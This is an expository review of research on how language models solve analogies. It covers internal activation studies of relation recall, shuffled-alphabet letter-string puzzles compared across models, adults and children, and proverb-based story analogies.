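A model that gets an analogy wrong may lack one of the facts, or it may have all of them and fail to connect them. Most tests cannot distinguish these two failures. When RoBERTa missed a question on E-KAR, for instance, nobody checked whether it could answer a direct question about the same things. *The Curious Case of Analogies*, by Taewhoo Lee and colleagues at Korea University, first checks whether a model has the facts and keeps only the analogies for which it does. The researchers then examined the models' internal activations to see where the models go wrong on those analogies.

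### Checking the facts first

One example from Lee and colleagues is "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to what?", where the answer is George Orwell. They took pairs like Persuasion and Jane Austen from the encyclopedic part of AnalogyKB, dropped relations that allow several answers ("interested in") or whose answers change over time ("head of state"), and combined the remaining pairs into 50,000 analogies. Each analogy then had to pass two filters, which they ran separately for each model.

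The knowledge filter tests both facts directly. The model has to complete "The author of Persuasion is" with Jane Austen and "The author of 1984 is" with George Orwell. If it misses either one, the filter removes the item, because a wrong answer to the analogy may come from not knowing the facts.

The shortcut filter, which the Google test lacks, removes items that the model can answer without the analogy. The researchers deleted Jane Austen from the prompt, leaving "Persuasion is to as 1984 is to", and then deleted the whole first pair, leaving "1984 is to". A model that still answers "George Orwell" has probably just produced the name it most associates with the book.

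The team tested three open models: Meta's Llama-2-13B, Google's Gemma-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. ("13B" means about 13 billion parameters.) Depending on the model, between 1,733 and 2,600 of the 50,000 analogies remained. Gemma got 43% of its remaining analogies right, Llama 47% and Qwen 57%.

So these models often failed an analogy even though they could state both facts. The percentages probably exaggerate how often this happens, because the shortcut filter removes many items that the model would have got right and leaves a selection of hard cases.

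The knowledge filter also tests the facts in only one form. Its prompt includes the relation, "author of", and the model has to supply the name. In the analogy, the model has to infer the relation from the two names. Another of the team's examples begins "True Romance is to Hans Zimmer", which doesn't state whether Zimmer directed the film or wrote its music. A model that can complete "The composer of True Romance is" may still fail to infer the relation "composer" from the pair.

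### Following the relation through the model

For each model, Lee and colleagues sampled 500 analogies that it got right and 500 that it got wrong, and compared what happened inside.

A language model of this kind reads from left to right. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier words into later ones. The prompt ends with the word "to", and the model predicts its answer from the activations at that position. Any information about Jane Austen or *1984* that the model uses in its answer therefore has to reach that final "to".

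The researchers first stopped the final "to" from drawing on a chosen earlier word, across about a fifth of the layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed. Blocking "Persuasion" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers made many right answers wrong. "Persuasion" probably matters only indirectly, because by then the model's representation of "Jane Austen" already includes the relevant information from it. When the model's original answer was wrong, blocking "as" also changed the output a good deal, mainly in the early and middle layers. This made the researchers suspect that information was getting lost or garbled on its way through "as".

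To find out what the activations contain, they used Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself to generate a description of one of its activations. They recorded the activation at "Jane Austen", then ran the model on a new prompt with a few solved examples, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of". The new prompt ended with "Persuasion is to" and a placeholder, whose activation they replaced with the recorded one. If the model then wrote "author of", they counted the relation as present. They used a similar prompt, with names and short descriptions, to test for information about the entity itself. They counted this test as a success if the model's description included a name from a list of related names they had extracted from Wikipedia.

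Information about the entities remained in the middle and upper layers whether the answer was right or wrong, but information about the relation was much scarcer when the answer was wrong. So in a typical failure, the activation still identifies Jane Austen, but the model fails to derive the relation "author of" from it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the activation stored the relation. The decoding prompt contains the title and the activation identifies the novelist, so the model could infer "author of" during decoding. For "1984", the decoding prompt even contains George Orwell. The gap between right and wrong answers is still some evidence, since the entities were equally easy to decode in both, but part of the gap may come from differences between the relations. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to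 identify relations from a model's activations and found that accuracy depended on the kind of relation, including how specific it was. If the wrong answers involved more relations that are hard to identify from activations, the relation would seem to fade even if the model processed it the same way.

### Repairing the wrong answers

A more direct test is to change the model or its input and see how the answer changes. Lee and colleagues did this for the relations "official language of", "author of" and "composer of". They took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced only the first pair, using a pair from an analogy with the same relation that the model had got right. For example, "The Sign of Four : Arthur Conan Doyle" might replace "Persuasion : Jane Austen".

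For the answers that were still wrong, the researchers copied the activation at the second name (here Arthur Conan Doyle) into the position of "as" to help transfer the relation to the second half of the analogy. The table gives the percentage of errors that each step corrected.

| Step | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New first pair | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| Copying, on the remaining errors | 25.9 | 38.1 | 30.5 |
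| Both steps together | 49.8 | 61.9 | 55.3 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models fail in two ways. Sometimes they don't extract the relation from the first pair, which a clearer example fixes. Sometimes they extract it but don't apply it to the new entity. The second repair, copying activations from the name to "as", worked best from the name's early and middle layers into the early layers of "as", which leaves the model several layers to process the copied information. Neither repair worked on 38% to 50% of the errors.

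The size of each effect is uncertain. The researchers did not try the reverse swap, so it is unclear how many right answers would turn wrong with a different first pair. If many would, the new pairs may have helped mostly by chance. The choice of example pair mattered this much when Rogers and colleagues used word vectors to find the partner of "marry". The copying figures are also inflated, because the team tried hundreds or more combinations of layers and the figures are for the best one.

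With "official language of", the copied word could sometimes be the answer itself, because many countries share a language. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) controls for this problem in the simpler task of recalling a single fact, by copying activations from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. If the model now answers "French", only the relation has moved, whereas "Japanese" means the copy has carried over the whole answer. At a middle layer of each model, the relation moved by itself 79% to 86% of the time, and the copied answer appeared at most 11% of the time. So activations can carry a relation separately from the things it connects, as Lee and colleagues' explanation requires.

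Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, tried supplying the relation by changing the model's activations. Attention consists of many small units called heads. When a prompt lists several pairs with the same relation, such as "new : old" and "short : long", about ten heads carry most of the information about the relation. The sum of their outputs is called a function vector. Adding the vector for "opposite" to the model's activations makes it more likely to answer "rich" with "poor", even without any examples in the prompt.

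Kang and colleagues improved such vectors for 118 relations with a little extra training and left the model itself unchanged. To solve a new analogy, they added the vectors together:

$$v = \sum_z w_z\, v_z$$

Here $v_z$ is the vector for relation $z$, and the weight $w_z$ depends on how well that relation leads from the first word of the source pair to the second. They then inserted $v$ while the model completed the other pair. They tested this on 40 analogies between distant subjects, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth", and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely words. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 22.5% to 43% for the much smaller GPT-2. The vectors made little difference on analogies within one subject, such as "blindness is to sight as deafness is to hearing", probably because ordinary word associations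 are enough to complete them.

These models evidently had usable knowledge of the relations but didn't apply it on their own. The evidence is thin, though, since a gain of 16.5 points on 40 problems is fewer than seven problems. Kang and colleagues also trained the rule for setting the weights on 2,430 other analogies, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format, as it seems to have for RoBERTa with AnalogyKB.

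### The step that people find hard

Lee and colleagues contrast their models with people, who mainly struggle to find the relation. Citing a 2017 study by Kubricht, Lu and Holyoak, they say that people can apply a relation to a new case fairly easily once they have found it. On this view, a person who grasps that Austen wrote *Persuasion* can then apply the same relation to *1984*, whereas the models seem to fail at this step in the cases that only copying repaired.

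The E-KAR scores fit this contrast. Naming the source's relation cut people's errors by a quarter, but it cut the errors of the best fine-tuned model on the Chinese questions by less than a tenth. People may have improved partly because they saw the questions twice.

The comparison also mixes different tasks. Kubricht and colleagues studied how people apply a solution from one problem to another without a hint, where the hard part is bound to be noticing the connection. Four-term analogies skip that step. According to Kang and colleagues, these become harder for people when the two pairs come from distant subjects, when the relation is abstract ("loss : grief" instead of "Beijing : China"), or when the example is atypical ("hot : cool" for opposites, instead of "hot : cold"). Distance between subjects could make the relation harder to apply as well as to find.

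*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) reports a related difference between people and models in a task about learning causes and effects. People used the structure they had learned in one environment as soon as they entered a new one, while models used it only after getting feedback from the new environment.

### Matching two stories

Lee and colleagues' second experiment used 360 sets of very short stories. Each set has a source story, a target that is analogous to it but mentions different things, and a distractor that shares many of the source's nouns. The researchers asked instruction-tuned versions of the models to pick the analogous story, presenting the two options in both orders, and counted an item as correct only if the model was right both times.

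They then trained probes on the activations at the end of the text to tell an analogous pair of stories (source and target) from a pair that was merely similar in wording (source and distractor). The probes were right 82.9% of the time on average in layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers represent analogical structure.

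A simpler explanation is that the probe detects shared nouns. In these materials, the analogous story almost always shares few nouns with the source, and the distractor always shares many. A probe that answers "not analogous" whenever it finds shared nouns would therefore do very well without any information about analogy. The original story sets also contain unrelated stories, which share neither nouns nor structure with the source. These are needed to tell the two explanations apart, but Lee and colleagues left them out.

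Their other measure, the mutual alignment score, avoids this problem. It compares the activations of every word in one story with those of every word in the other, by cosine similarity. Two words are a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar word. For stories of $m$ and $n$ words,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}$$

Suppose the source is about water that flows through a pipe into a house, and the target is about air that flows through the windpipe into the lungs. With only three words from each, the similarities might be as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

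| | air | windpipe | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| pipe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| house | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

"Water" is most similar to "air", and "air" to "water", so they match. So do "pipe" and "windpipe". "House" is most similar to "windpipe", but "windpipe" is most similar to "pipe", so "house" has no partner. Two of the three words have mutual matches, so the score is 0.67. If a distractor about a flooded house had only one mutual match in three, it would score 0.33, and the analogous story would score higher by 0.33.

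When the models chose correctly, the analogous story had the higher score in every layer, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. When they chose wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers. Shared nouns should raise the distractor's score, so shared wording can't explain the result for correct choices. The experiment also includes a comparison with a wrong option, which *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* lacked in its experiment with E-KAR.

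The score resembles Gentner's one-to-one rule, but it doesn't check the relations. It would be just as high if "water" were wrongly paired with "lungs" and "house" with "air". It also counts every word, so two occurrences of "the" could match. A high score shows that the model pairs the words of two stories neatly, but it is at most a hint that the pairs are right.

### How a network can learn the facts without the analogy

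Nothing in these experiments explains why a model would learn two facts and not the connection. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified network. They study inferences from one shared property to another. In their example, the pika has feathers, the finch has feathers, and the pika is a bird, so the finch is probably a bird too. (Real pikas are small mammals, but the truth of the facts doesn't matter for the proof.)

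If the network trains on all three facts together and sees the two about feathers often enough, its internal vectors for the pika and the finch become nearly parallel, and whatever it then learns about one carries over to the other. The order of learning matters. A network that first learns that both animals have feathers, and only then that the pika is a bird, infers that the finch is a bird. A network that first learns that the finch has feathers and the pika is a bird, and only later that the pika has feathers, learns all three facts but doesn't infer that the finch is a bird.

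Experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory. But Gentner would hardly call this an analogy, since having feathers is an attribute and the two animals are simply alike. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition also covers word analogies if each pair of words counts as one thing. That seems fair, but they prove nothing about how a network comes to treat a pair that way.

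*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* comes closer to testing relations. The researchers trained a tiny network on facts about 20 invented items in two groups, where the relations within one group exactly mirrored those in the other. The network memorised the facts, then learned to chain two of them, and only later learned to match items with their counterparts in the other group. When there were too few kinds of relation, it never learned to match them, presumably because only an item's relations identify its counterpart. Larger networks learned to chain facts more reliably but weren't consistently better at matching.

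Once the network could match items, it found each item's counterpart by adding the same vector. The Google test uses the same arithmetic, and this setting was designed to suit it, with a perfect correspondence and a special symbol that marked when to make the analogy. When the researchers made some of the correspondences wrong, performance fell.

### Relations that survive a change of format

The models that Lee and colleagues tested are small and came out in 2023 and 2024, and "author of" is a very simple relation. Newer models do far better on word analogies, and the best ones that Liu and colleagues tested roughly matched people. The error rates of Llama-2 and Gemma are therefore weak evidence about current systems. Stronger models may still have relational knowledge that they fail to use, but researchers outside the companies that build them can study this only in models whose activations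 they can access.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked whether a model encodes a relation such as "is the opposite of" in the same way however the question is put. If $x$ is a prompt about the relation and $t$ is a change that keeps the relation, such as a translation into French, an abstract representation $f$ should satisfy

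$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

They wrote each problem as an open question in English, an open question in another language and a multiple-choice question. For each attention head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if prompts with the same relation produced similar outputs whatever the format. They added up the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector.

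The concept vectors for "antonym" and "category" (table, furniture) had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the vector encoded the correct relation but the model still failed to produce the right word, much like the failures of application that Lee and colleagues found.

A year later, in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, the same researchers (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether models use these vectors. They studied seven relations in four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They ranked the attention heads by how consistently each head encoded a relation across formats, and separately by how much it influenced the answer. The most influential heads make up a function vector. In the two large models, the two lists shared at most one of their top 20 heads.

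The difference shows up when researchers use the vectors to steer a model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty", which the model tended to translate. A concept vector for "antonym" made "sweet" much more likely, whether it was extracted from English, French or multiple-choice questions. The function vector did so only when it came from English questions. Extracted from French questions, it made French opposites more likely, and extracted from multiple-choice questions, it made an opening bracket more likely, as the start of an answer like "(a)".

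So the larger models do contain an abstract version of the relation, but they seem to answer mostly by other means that depend on the format. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the abstract heads may recognise the relation while other heads act on it, or that they may be a backup that usually does nothing. This matters for every result that uses a probe, including the 82.9% for stories. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) also warn in *When Models Know More Than They Say* that a probe can find information the model never uses.

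Other work on open models is more optimistic. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama3-70B works out an abstract rule from examples. Early attention heads replace the words with something like variables, based on how the words relate. Later heads continue the pattern in the variables, and others look up the word the predicted variable stands for. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) finds shared structure even between distant subjects. Inside the models, the step from icy water to boiling water resembles the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, although the sentences used to extract the water concepts never mentioned temperature.

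The clearest failure in the 2025 study concerned "previous" and "next". Opiełka and colleagues found no head that encoded either relation across formats. The best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as "antonym". The 70-billion-parameter model got 98% right on questions about familiar lists, such as which day follows Monday, but 62% when it had to find the item before or after a marker in an arbitrary row of words or letters. It may well have learned weekdays, months and the alphabet as separate lists, without a shared representation of "next". Opiełka and colleagues looked only for representations that a simple linear comparison can detect, so the model could have one in a more complicated form.

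## Letter-string puzzles: analogies that need almost no knowledge

Hofstadter introduced letter-string puzzles in 1979. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl. The puzzles rely mainly on the relation "next", for which Opiełka and colleagues found no shared representation. Hofstadter's group wrote a program called Copycat to solve them, and researchers now give the puzzles to language models. They are a useful comparison for knowledge-intensive analogies because the solver still has to find a mapping but needs to know only the order of the alphabet and the idea of a next letter. Researchers can even replace the familiar order by printing a new alphabet in the question.

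### One puzzle in two alphabets

Suppose a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. Only the last letter of a b c d changes, from d to the next letter of the alphabet. The last letter of i j k l is l, and the letter after it is m, so the answer is i j k m.

The rule "change the last letter to e" also fits the example and gives i j k e. A single example cannot exclude this answer, but the rule carries over a particular letter instead of a relation between letters. Researchers mark i j k m as correct, partly on their own intuition and partly because most people give that answer.

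The same puzzle can be set in a shuffled alphabet, such as the one in *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023). The first half of that alphabet runs x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the second half runs a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

Here x y l k changes to x y l w, and the solver must work out what t n j r changes to. In this alphabet w follows k, so the rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after r is q, so the answer is t n j q. A solver who mistakenly uses the usual alphabet will answer t n j s.

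Most studies use six kinds of change, which the table shows in both alphabets.

| Change | Normal alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | x y l k → x y l k w |
| Successor (last letter moves on) | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Predecessor (first letter moves back) | b c d e → a c d e | y l k w → x l k w |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e | x y y l k w → x y l k w |
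| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | x y l m w → x y l k w |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | x k l y w → x y l k w |

In a harder version, the last letter moves two places instead of one, so x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a. Researchers call the one-place problems interval-1 and the two-place problems interval-2.

### GPT-3 against undergraduates

The current dispute began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles in the normal alphabet to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the easiest problems, the two halves differed only in their letters. The others had one to three further differences, called "generalisations". For example, when the second half doubles each letter, a solver who is shown a b c d → a b c e has to change i i j j k k l l to i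 i j j k k m m.

GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times those of the students, and most of its lead came from the easiest problems. Each added generalisation roughly halved GPT-3's odds and cut the students' by a third. Problem types that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (correlation .70). GPT-3 also did well, though less evenly, when the second half of a puzzle used words, as in "a b c → a b d, cold cool warm → ?", where the answer is "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues inferred that it had an abstract notion of succession that applied to temperatures as well as letters.

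The finding that GPT-3 outperformed people was less secure than the finding that it performed similarly to them. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with participants recruited online, who did better than the original Los Angeles students on the easiest problems, where GPT-3 had been ahead. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) ran a replication with Mixtral, an open model, in a paper also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and found that it had no advantage over people on letter strings.

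### What happens when the alphabet changes

Hodel and West doubted that the puzzles were new to GPT-3. Webb and colleagues had acknowledged, while their paper was under review, that a number of web pages discuss letter strings. ChatGPT could also produce examples when asked, but Hodel and West considered this circumstantial evidence because ChatGPT was trained on more text than GPT-3. They then wrote versions unlikely to be on the web, using the shuffled alphabet and an interval of two.

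On four of the six kinds of change, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of these problems right. It was about as accurate as before only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting. This may be because neither requires finding a new letter in the alphabet. A repeated letter is visible whatever the alphabet's order, and a sorting problem already contains all the letters of its answer. The 121 University of Washington students who took the same test did about as well on the altered problems as on the original ones.

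Lewis and Mitchell varied how strange the alphabet was by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 of its letters, and they also made alphabets from symbols that are not letters. They tested three OpenAI models and 263 people, who each solved 14 puzzles. The table gives the percentage correct over all these alphabets, including the normal one.

| Solver | No generalisation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
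| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On problems without generalisations, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet got stranger, and worst with symbols. The contrast faded on harder problems because people did badly on those too, in any alphabet. (GPT-3's figure for one generalisation flatters it, because the researchers lost access to the model before they could test it on the symbols.)

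When Opiełka and colleagues gave the open model Llama 3.1 70B one solved example per puzzle, its accuracy also fell as the alphabet moved away from the usual order.

### Is it a counting problem?

Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles test counting as well as analogy. A solver who works by position has to count through the new alphabet to find each letter's place, and language models were known to count badly. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

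In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. Without being told to write code or that positions mattered, GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up each letter's position in the puzzle's reordered alphabet. Counting from zero, the first string was at 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second at 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter had moved two places, so it moved f from position 6 to position 8 and correctly answered k w b t.

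With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 interval-1 problems and 30 of 60 interval-2 problems, which was not significantly different from the scores of about 200 people recruited online. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 without code scored 21.7%. The GPT-4 model that could write code scored 22.5% when they told it not to, so the improvement came from using code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped only a little.

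Two further results support the explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, it was right 10.8% of the time, although the true distance was never more than two places. On interval-2 problems that asked for a longer sequence, GPT-4 failed in nine of ten attempts. In those nine it assumed the interval was one instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth it measured the interval and got the answer right.

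Many of its other mistakes followed a reasonable rule. If x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, but it gives h a q r j. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors fitted an alternative rule like this, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier experiment by Lewis and Mitchell.

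GPT-4 seems to have been able to find the rule and apply it once it had the positions. It probably wasn't recalling the published problems, since it did about equally well on a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers made up. Critics can still object that the code turns the strange puzzle into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues agree, but answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones. This is a good reply for the system as a whole, because GPT-4 chose the conversion itself.

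Trouble with counting doesn't explain every failure, though. An interval-1 puzzle can be solved without counting, because the next letter is printed beside the current one. Lewis and Mitchell asked their models directly for the letter before or after a given one in each altered alphabet. The models' answers were mostly right, but they still failed puzzles that depended on finding that letter.

The same studies also used three-by-three grids of digits in which the rows and columns follow rules and one cell is blank. GPT-4 solved 81.0% of these when the blank was in the last cell, but 47.7% when Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random cell. People scored 71.5% and 77.1%. Moving the blank adds no counting, and GPT-4 could identify the blank's position. The last cell is probably easier for a language model because filling it continues the text. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's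 score (79.2%) in grids whose rules didn't depend on the order of the digits. GPT-4's difficulty with a strange alphabet therefore seems to come from the order of the symbols rather than their unfamiliarity.

### Children and an alphabet of symbols

Those comparisons used adults, who have had decades of practice with ordered lists. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) also tested children aged seven to nine, 42 of them from a Dutch Montessori school. The children, 62 adults and four language models attempted the same five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. Part of the invented alphabet runs @ % ! ^ #, so if @ % changes to @ !, then ! ^ changes to ! #. The table gives the percentage correct.

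| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models scored above the children in the Latin alphabet, and all four scored below them in symbols. The children had no trouble with the change. Practice may partly explain this, because everyone saw the same rules in the same order three times. The models could also have benefited from practice, since each prompt included the earlier puzzles and the model's answers.

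Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could find a letter's neighbours. Llama did well in Latin and Greek but badly with symbols on both this test and the analogies, so trouble with the order of the symbols could explain its failures. Claude 3.5 found neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies dropped by 22 points, so finding neighbours was not its main obstacle.

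In every alphabet, the models had no difficulty with rules that only repeat a letter, which don't depend on alphabetical order. With symbols, they struggled when a rule went backwards or skipped a place. Children also found going backwards hard. One puzzle turns c d into b d and asks what m m n n becomes (the answer is l l n n). Across the versions of this puzzle in all the alphabets, adults scored 81%, children 38% and the models between 20% and 44%. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that models find "previous" harder than "next" because they are trained to predict the next piece of text. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) found the same imbalance in three-letter puzzles, where two small models largely solved "next" after two examples. On "previous", one of the two, a Gemma model from Google, always copied the unchanged last letter but got the changed first letter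 right only 23.6% of the time.

The models also made a kind of mistake that the adults and children never made. In 5% to 21% of their answers, they copied the change literally, for example by answering g c c instead of g i i to "if a b changes to a c c, what does g h change to?"

Stevenson and colleagues conclude that a model needs an alphabet to be stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can't build a new one from a list in the prompt. Their design limits this conclusion, because the models could write at most ten tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, which left no room to work anything out. A child taking the test could look back and forth along the alphabet for as long as they needed.

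### Do the failures persist?

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the shuffled alphabet to five newer models. Each model attempted 1,200 problems, half at each interval and divided equally among the six kinds of change.

| Model | Interval 1 (%) | Interval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 90.5 | 85.3 |
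| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 58.7 | 29.5 |

GPT-5.4, the strongest model, no longer shows the failure that Hodel and West reported. It scored at least 93% on every kind of change at both intervals, whereas GPT-3 had scored below 10% on four of the six. Even at its lowest effort setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the interval-1 problems.

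The weaker models still struggle with some tasks, most commonly fixing a sequence. At interval 2, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these problems right, GLM-5.3 got 7% and Qwen3.8-27B got 3%. DeepSeek did worst on sorting, where it got 30% right. Some of these errors may be defensible answers, because Long and colleagues accepted only one answer per problem. In the 2024 experiment, all ten of GPT-4's mistakes on interval-2 fixing problems followed a valid alternative rule.

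Four of the five models beat the human reference for interval 2, but the 97 people whom Webb and colleagues tested scored only 51.5%, which is a low bar. Those people found interval 2 clearly harder than interval 1, while Hodel and West's students solved altered problems about as well as normal ones. A model that scores 60% on this test could therefore be better or worse than people, depending on which group it is compared with.

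Recent models may also have seen the shuffled alphabet in training, which shuffling was meant to prevent. Hodel and West published the alphabet in 2023, and Long and colleagues used no other. Webb's second alphabet made no difference to GPT-4, which suggests that the risk is small. A new shuffle would be easy to make and would settle the question. Long and colleagues also tested no model from Anthropic or Google.

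### Putting some knowledge back

All these puzzles contain every fact the solver needs. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) designed an intermediate kind, where the answer is a row of symbols but the rule depends on what words mean. In one puzzle, a horse, a cat and a dog each become four asterisks, an ant and a bee each become six exclamation marks, and a chicken becomes two exclamation marks. The solver must work out what a human becomes. The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols is the number of legs and asterisks mark mammals.

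Anyone who knows the word "human" knows these two facts. The hard part is picking them out from everything else one knows about animals, such as where they live and what they eat. Chalmers and colleagues accused earlier programs of skipping this step.

The researchers gave these puzzles to 62 people, mostly students at Brown University, and to several language models. Some puzzles depended on one property and some on two, and half of them involved a number. Anthropic's Claude 3 did about as well as people on every type. GPT-4 did better than people when the rule combined two categorical properties, such as sex and generation in a family, giving the expected answer about 70% of the time compared with their 40%. It did worse when the rule involved a numerical property, such as the number of legs, with 20% to 30% compared with 50% to 60% for people.

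GPT-4 also wrote rows of the wrong length in a check that didn't involve the meanings of words. This suggests that the failure on legs was a counting failure, as Webb and colleagues had argued about the alphabets, rather than an inability to relate an animal to its properties.

A second experiment, with 132 people, tested how much the models relied on meaning. In a typical puzzle, "square" becomes C C C, "rectangle" becomes c c c, "circle" becomes C C, and the solver has to work out what "oval" becomes (c c). The words help, since a rectangle is to a square roughly as an oval is to a circle, but the puzzle can be solved from the symbols alone. Given only the symbols, people and GPT-4 gave the expected answer about 90% of the time, and Claude 3 about 80%.

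Musker and colleagues then replaced the words with unrelated ones, so that the four rows began with "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug". People's scores fell by about 15 points from the version with meaningful words. They mostly noticed that the words were useless and ignored them. Claude 3 fell by about 50 points and GPT-4 by about 60, although both had shown that they could solve the puzzle from the symbols. These two models and Llama 3.1 405B also did worse when the rows were reordered, which made no difference to people.

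Because of this reliance on meaning, letter-string scores can overstate or understate a model's ability at knowledge-intensive analogy. A model can do well on familiar material partly because it is familiar, as GPT-3 did with the normal alphabet, and its score is then weak evidence of how it would handle a relation it has seldom seen. But a model that relies on meaning does worst on shuffled letters, which have none, and may be much better at comparing two companies or two chemical processes, where it can use the meanings of the words. GPT-4, for example, solved only about a fifth of the shuffled puzzles without code but did better than people on the SAT analogies.

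It is just as hard to generalize from GPT-5.4's near-perfect score to knowledge-intensive analogies. A shuffled-alphabet puzzle involves 26 letters and a single relation between them, all given in the prompt. Someone judging whether one company's collapse is a warning to another must choose among thousands of facts, most of them irrelevant, and may not know the one that matters.

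## Stories that share a plot but not a subject

A short story, unlike a shuffled-alphabet puzzle, usually leaves out its own point, and often its characters' motives too. Consider these three:

- A new CEO, in a rush of adrenaline, goes after a small startup. Months later it turns out that the startup is of little use and that the bid is costing a fortune.
- A cook looks back on three burned turkeys, blames too much oil in the fryer, and admits to not having known any better at the time.
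- A new CEO decides to change the chip in the company's laptops, then realises that the new chip won't work with the old hardware and the company needs an entirely new laptop.

The question is whether the second or the third story is the better analogy to the first. The intended answer is the turkey story, because it and the startup story both illustrate the proverb "hindsight is always twenty-twenty". Neither story mentions the proverb, so the reader has to supply it, and also has to know that a bid commits money before anyone knows the outcome. Some readers will hesitate because the CEO with the chip also learns something late, but that story seems to illustrate a different saying, perhaps "new wine in old bottles".

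### Grouping stories by proverb

The three stories come from a test that Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *ARN* (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives). They started with ePiC, a collection of 2,500 short stories that online workers had written to illustrate 250 English proverbs. They merged proverbs with the same meaning, which left 223, and counted two stories as analogous if both illustrated the same one, reasoning that a proverb sums up a story's causal structure.

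To measure surface similarity, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 list each story's characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations. They then counted on how many of these five lists a distractor matched the original story, and a match on three or more made it a "near" distractor. This gives four kinds of comparison:

| | Same proverb | Different proverb |
|---|---|---|
| Similar on the surface | Near analogy | Near distractor |
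| Different on the surface | Far analogy | Far distractor |

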